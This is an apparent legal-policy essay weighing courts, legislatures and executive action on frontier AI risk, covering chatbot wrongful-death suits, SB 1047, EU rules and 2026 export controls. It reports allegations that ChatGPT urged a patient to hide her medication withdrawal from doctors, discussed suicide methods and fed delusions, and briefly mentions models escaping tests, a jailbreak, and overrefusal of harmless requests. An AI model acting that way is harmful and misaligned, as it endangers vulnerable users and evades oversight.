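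On this reasoning, chatbot conversations about suicide are a good subject for a rule. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. AI models escape from tests much less often, and the next escape may look quite different. But frequency alone isn't enough to decide what to do about rare disasters, because a rule that prevents one may be worth having even if no court ever applies it.

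### The cost of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) compare passing a law to investing in a productive asset. The costs are immediate, the benefits are later and uncertain, and lawmakers cannot recover the costs if the law turns out to be useless. They may therefore do better to wait until they know more. According to Fagan and Khan, the model favours delay when the costs are unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law will be worth more later, and its immediate benefits are small.

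Suppose a safety rule would cost developers and the government $100 million, none of it recoverable. The hazard has a 50 percent chance of being real, and everyone will know within a year whether it is. If it is real, the rule would prevent $40 million of harm in the first year and $200 million afterwards.

- Acting now: 0.5 × ($40 million + $200 million) − $100 million = $20 million
- Waiting a year: 0.5 × ($200 million − $100 million) = $50 million

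Waiting is better by $30 million, even though people may get hurt in the meantime, because half the time the legislature avoids paying for a useless rule.

Now suppose that a real hazard would also carry a 1 percent chance of an accident causing $10 billion of harm in the first year, and that the rule would prevent it. This raises the value of acting now by $50 million, to $70 million. The legislature should then act immediately, since it can repeal a useless rule but cannot undo the accident. Waiting is worth even less if only the accident would reveal that the hazard was real, because the legislature would learn nothing until it was too late.

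The answer depends on the 1 percent chance, which for an AI catastrophe would be a guess. If the chance were below 0.6 percent, waiting would still be better in this example.

The published version, *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004), allows for the possibility that lawmakers learn by enacting a law early. This favours inexpensive duties to test models and report incidents, which produce the information a legislature would otherwise wait for. Leaving a hazard entirely to negligence law means waiting, because a court cannot act until somebody sues.

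### Making law from one case

Lawyers have traditionally seen an advantage in waiting for a real case, because it shows the judge how a legal principle affects actual people. *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) argues that a real case is as likely to mislead the judge as to help. A judge who makes law for thousands of future disputes has to guess what they will look like, and psychologists have found that people overestimate how typical a vivid example is. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane, for example, will exaggerate the chance of another. The judge also has to decide the case at hand, and so is drawn to whatever rule gives the right result for the people in the courtroom.

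One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official had won a libel verdict that threatened newspapers covering the civil rights movement. The U.S. Supreme Court, which had rarely considered libel before, ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. No other country adopted this rule in the following forty years. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have chosen it if they had simply been asked to write a libel law for public figures, though he does not claim that it is wrong.

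IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit that could raise a similar problem. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. They argue that OpenAI should have put prescription advice off-limits, as it did with reproducing copyrighted text. A jury will hear in detail about Wan's death but much less about the other people who ask ChatGPT about their health. There are more than 300 million of them a week by OpenAI's count, and some would lose useful information under a broad ban.

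The court could avoid this by ruling only that a chatbot must not encourage patients to deceive their doctors. Schauer accepts that judges can rule this narrowly, but such a ruling gives other developers little guidance.

In a reply to Schauer, Sherwin finds Schauer's point about bias persuasive but thinks the verdict on judge-made law may be too harsh. Rachlinski, in another reply, contrasts the way courts build law from the ground up with the way legislatures build it from the top down. Deciding one dispute at a time at least gives later judges a chance to notice that the first case was unusual.

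Legislators can also give too much weight to one event. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) extend this warning to statutes and regulations that follow a striking incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a quick response to the Hugging Face hack, is an obvious candidate for this mistake.

Some disputes are also unsuitable for courts because they have so many connected parts that nobody can sensibly argue about one alone. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, calls such problems "polycentric" and compares them to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a woman left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". How much a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it gets the Renoir, so lawyers could not usefully argue about one picture at a time.

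An ordinary accident case can hide a problem of this kind. Fuller imagines a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing. The court hears evidence about only that crossing, but if nothing distinguishes it from the rest, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line. Suppose there are 1,000 crossings, and each underpass would prevent 0.02 deaths on average but cause 0.03 through blasting and other building accidents. Building them all would prevent 20 deaths and cause 30.

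Decisions about a frontier model often affect many people at once, because millions use the same system. If a developer retrains a model to refuse one dangerous kind of request, the model may also start refusing harmless ones. The users affected can't speak in a lawsuit between the developer and one family.

Fuller thought nearly every case was polycentric to some degree, and that courts could cope if they revised their precedents freely as new problems appeared. Where courts could not cope, he thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable. A vote on a bill is neither, but an agency that can adjust many safety requirements together comes closer to managerial direction, and Dean Ball's proposal for negotiated AI liability is an example of contract. Fuller's argument therefore supports having a legislature create an agency more than having it write the detailed rules itself.

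### The chatbot suits

American courts now have many AI cases, including at least 32 against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered twelve of these to be coordinated; their plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The count also includes Florida's suit, the Wan family's, the nonprofit's suit over the Hugging Face hack, three about a mass shooting and a federal case about a murder and suicide.

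The most important ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about Sewell Setzer's death. A federal trial judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's output as speech. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech.

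This ruling came fifteen months after Setzer's death and settled neither question. The judge had decided only that the case could continue. A federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind other courts, and because the case settled in January 2026, no appeals court would review the ruling. In October OpenAI asked a federal court in the same state to dismiss the three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) summarises the company's argument as being that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product".

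The other leading cases have not produced an answer either:

| Case | Harm | First suit | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss it in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | August 2025 | Apparently no verdict |
| Suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | December 2025 | Procedural ruling in April 2026 |
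| The Wan family's suit | February 2026 | October 2026 | Apparently no ruling |

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from improper or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. If a court decides the case, it could become an early test of how specifically a developer must have foreseen a harm.

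Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI, Adams's in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The two juries could therefore reach different verdicts about the same conversations. The attorneys general have added to this problem, because nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

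Developers also replace models faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from its consumer app the day after her death, eight months before her parents sued. A ruling that GPT-4o's design was defective could still matter for later models, since developers might again make a chatbot too agreeable. But National Law Review expects the main legal questions to reach appeals courts "before the decade is out", and developers will have replaced their models many times by then.

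Settlements cause a further delay. Kaplow observed that a court's first decision under a standard can serve as a rule for later cases. If the first family settles without a ruling, it gets its money sooner, but the next family has to pay lawyers to make the same argument. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company that expects many lawsuits can settle the ones it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win. Appeals courts then see a selection of cases that favours the company. Nothing shows that AI developers are doing this deliberately, although Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* after failing to have it dismissed.

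An offer to one family is less likely to deter state attorneys general, but they also settle, as they did with Meta in August 2026. Their suits show how quickly someone can bring a new hazard to court. The October complaints cite OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face hack, which had happened three months earlier, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules. The states could sue this quickly because their legislatures had already passed broad consumer protection laws.

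### The legislative record

California's legislature tried to act before a catastrophe by passing SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

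That was a fair criticism of the threshold, but the veto left even the largest models without a rule. The legislature tried again with SB 53, which dropped the duty of reasonable care and concentrated on disclosure. The courts took roughly as long as the legislature. The sponsor introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the month Setzer died, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the month the companies agreed to settle. In those 23 months, the legislature produced a weakened statute that applies to every large frontier developer, and the *Garcia* litigation produced a private settlement covering five suits.

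Other legislators have done worse. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU's new product liability rules offer similar help, but only for claims about defective products, and other claims depend on national law.

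Europe's AI Act shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The final text presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Four months after the Act came into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3, that roughly matched leading American ones on many tests. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate allows six operations for each parameter and token:

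6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is only a third of the threshold. But the Act's drafters expected such problems, so they let the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. In Kaplow's terms, they made the rule cheaper to replace, so it matters less when technology overtakes it.

Legislation does not guarantee uniform rules either. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that by July legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Only Congress could replace the state laws with a single set of rules, and its proposals are still pending.

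### Export controls in June 2026

While Congress debated, the executive branch acted within days. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

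Neither a damages suit nor a new statute could have worked so quickly, and that speed would matter a great deal if a released model were about to cause a disaster. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and not by formal tests or agreed thresholds.

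The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the export rules as a "strained fit". The bureau that administers them had said that potential access to output that does not yet exist is not a release. The administration had also rescinded, in May 2025, a rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing that Congress has not explicitly authorised. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same secret process to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

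The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not even know which models it covered. The libertarian Cato Institute usually disagrees with the progressive Center for American Progress about regulation, but it makes much the same complaint in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warning that officials can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or set of rules to limit them.

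The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. In February the defence secretary announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal judge struck down one such designation in August, partly because it violated the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different statute. Courts can therefore check this kind of power, but these rulings took about six months, while the export controls lasted 18 days. The administration gave so little justification for the controls that outsiders cannot tell whether they made anyone safer.

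### Expertise and industry influence

Few judges or legislators know much about frontier AI, so both depend on other people's knowledge. A lawsuit can bring out detailed evidence, and the attorneys general already rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions. However, the next case may go to a judge who lacks the expertise the first one gained. A legislature can create an agency whose staff keep learning. The June episode suggests that having expert staff isn't enough, because the government employed people who could test models but apparently acted without a formal test. A statute would also have to require officials to use test results before they restrict a model.

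Companies have openly tried to influence legislators. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Partly in response to Anthropic, the bill's sponsor removed a proposed state agency before the final vote and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers launched a political group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, Axel Voss, the legislator in charge of the AI Liability Directive, blamed industry lobbying for its withdrawal.

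Lobbying does not prove capture, since Newsom's objection to the threshold was reasonable regardless of who else made it, and some of the changes to SB 1047 may have improved the bill. But the bill's history still contains more evidence of influence than anyone has found in the courts, where a company cannot privately suggest wording to a judge. A company's advantage in court comes from its money, its experience and its choice of which cases to settle.

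Secret negotiations with the executive may carry the greatest risk of favouritism, because competitors and the public cannot see what a company has offered or received. Legislative hearings and contested lawsuits at least leave a public record.

### Democratic authority

A decision about how much catastrophic risk to accept affects millions of people who will never be parties to a lawsuit. Voters can replace the legislators who make that decision, but not a San Francisco jury whose verdict changes a product used all over the world. This is a strong reason for legislatures to decide which risks are acceptable, even if courts are better at finding out what happened in a particular accident.

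It is a weaker reason to stop courts from acting in the meantime. Legislatures can change the duty of care at any time, so judges who apply it to AI are not overriding them. The attorneys general of all eight states that sued in October are elected. Elected officials can also block each other, as when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after both houses of the legislature had passed it.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Officials would have to disclose any use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. This would keep much of the speed of the June action while providing the legal authority that action lacked.

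Only courts can settle whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes, and the ruling in *Garcia* left that question open. If that writing is protected, a licensing law would probably need clear criteria, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal.
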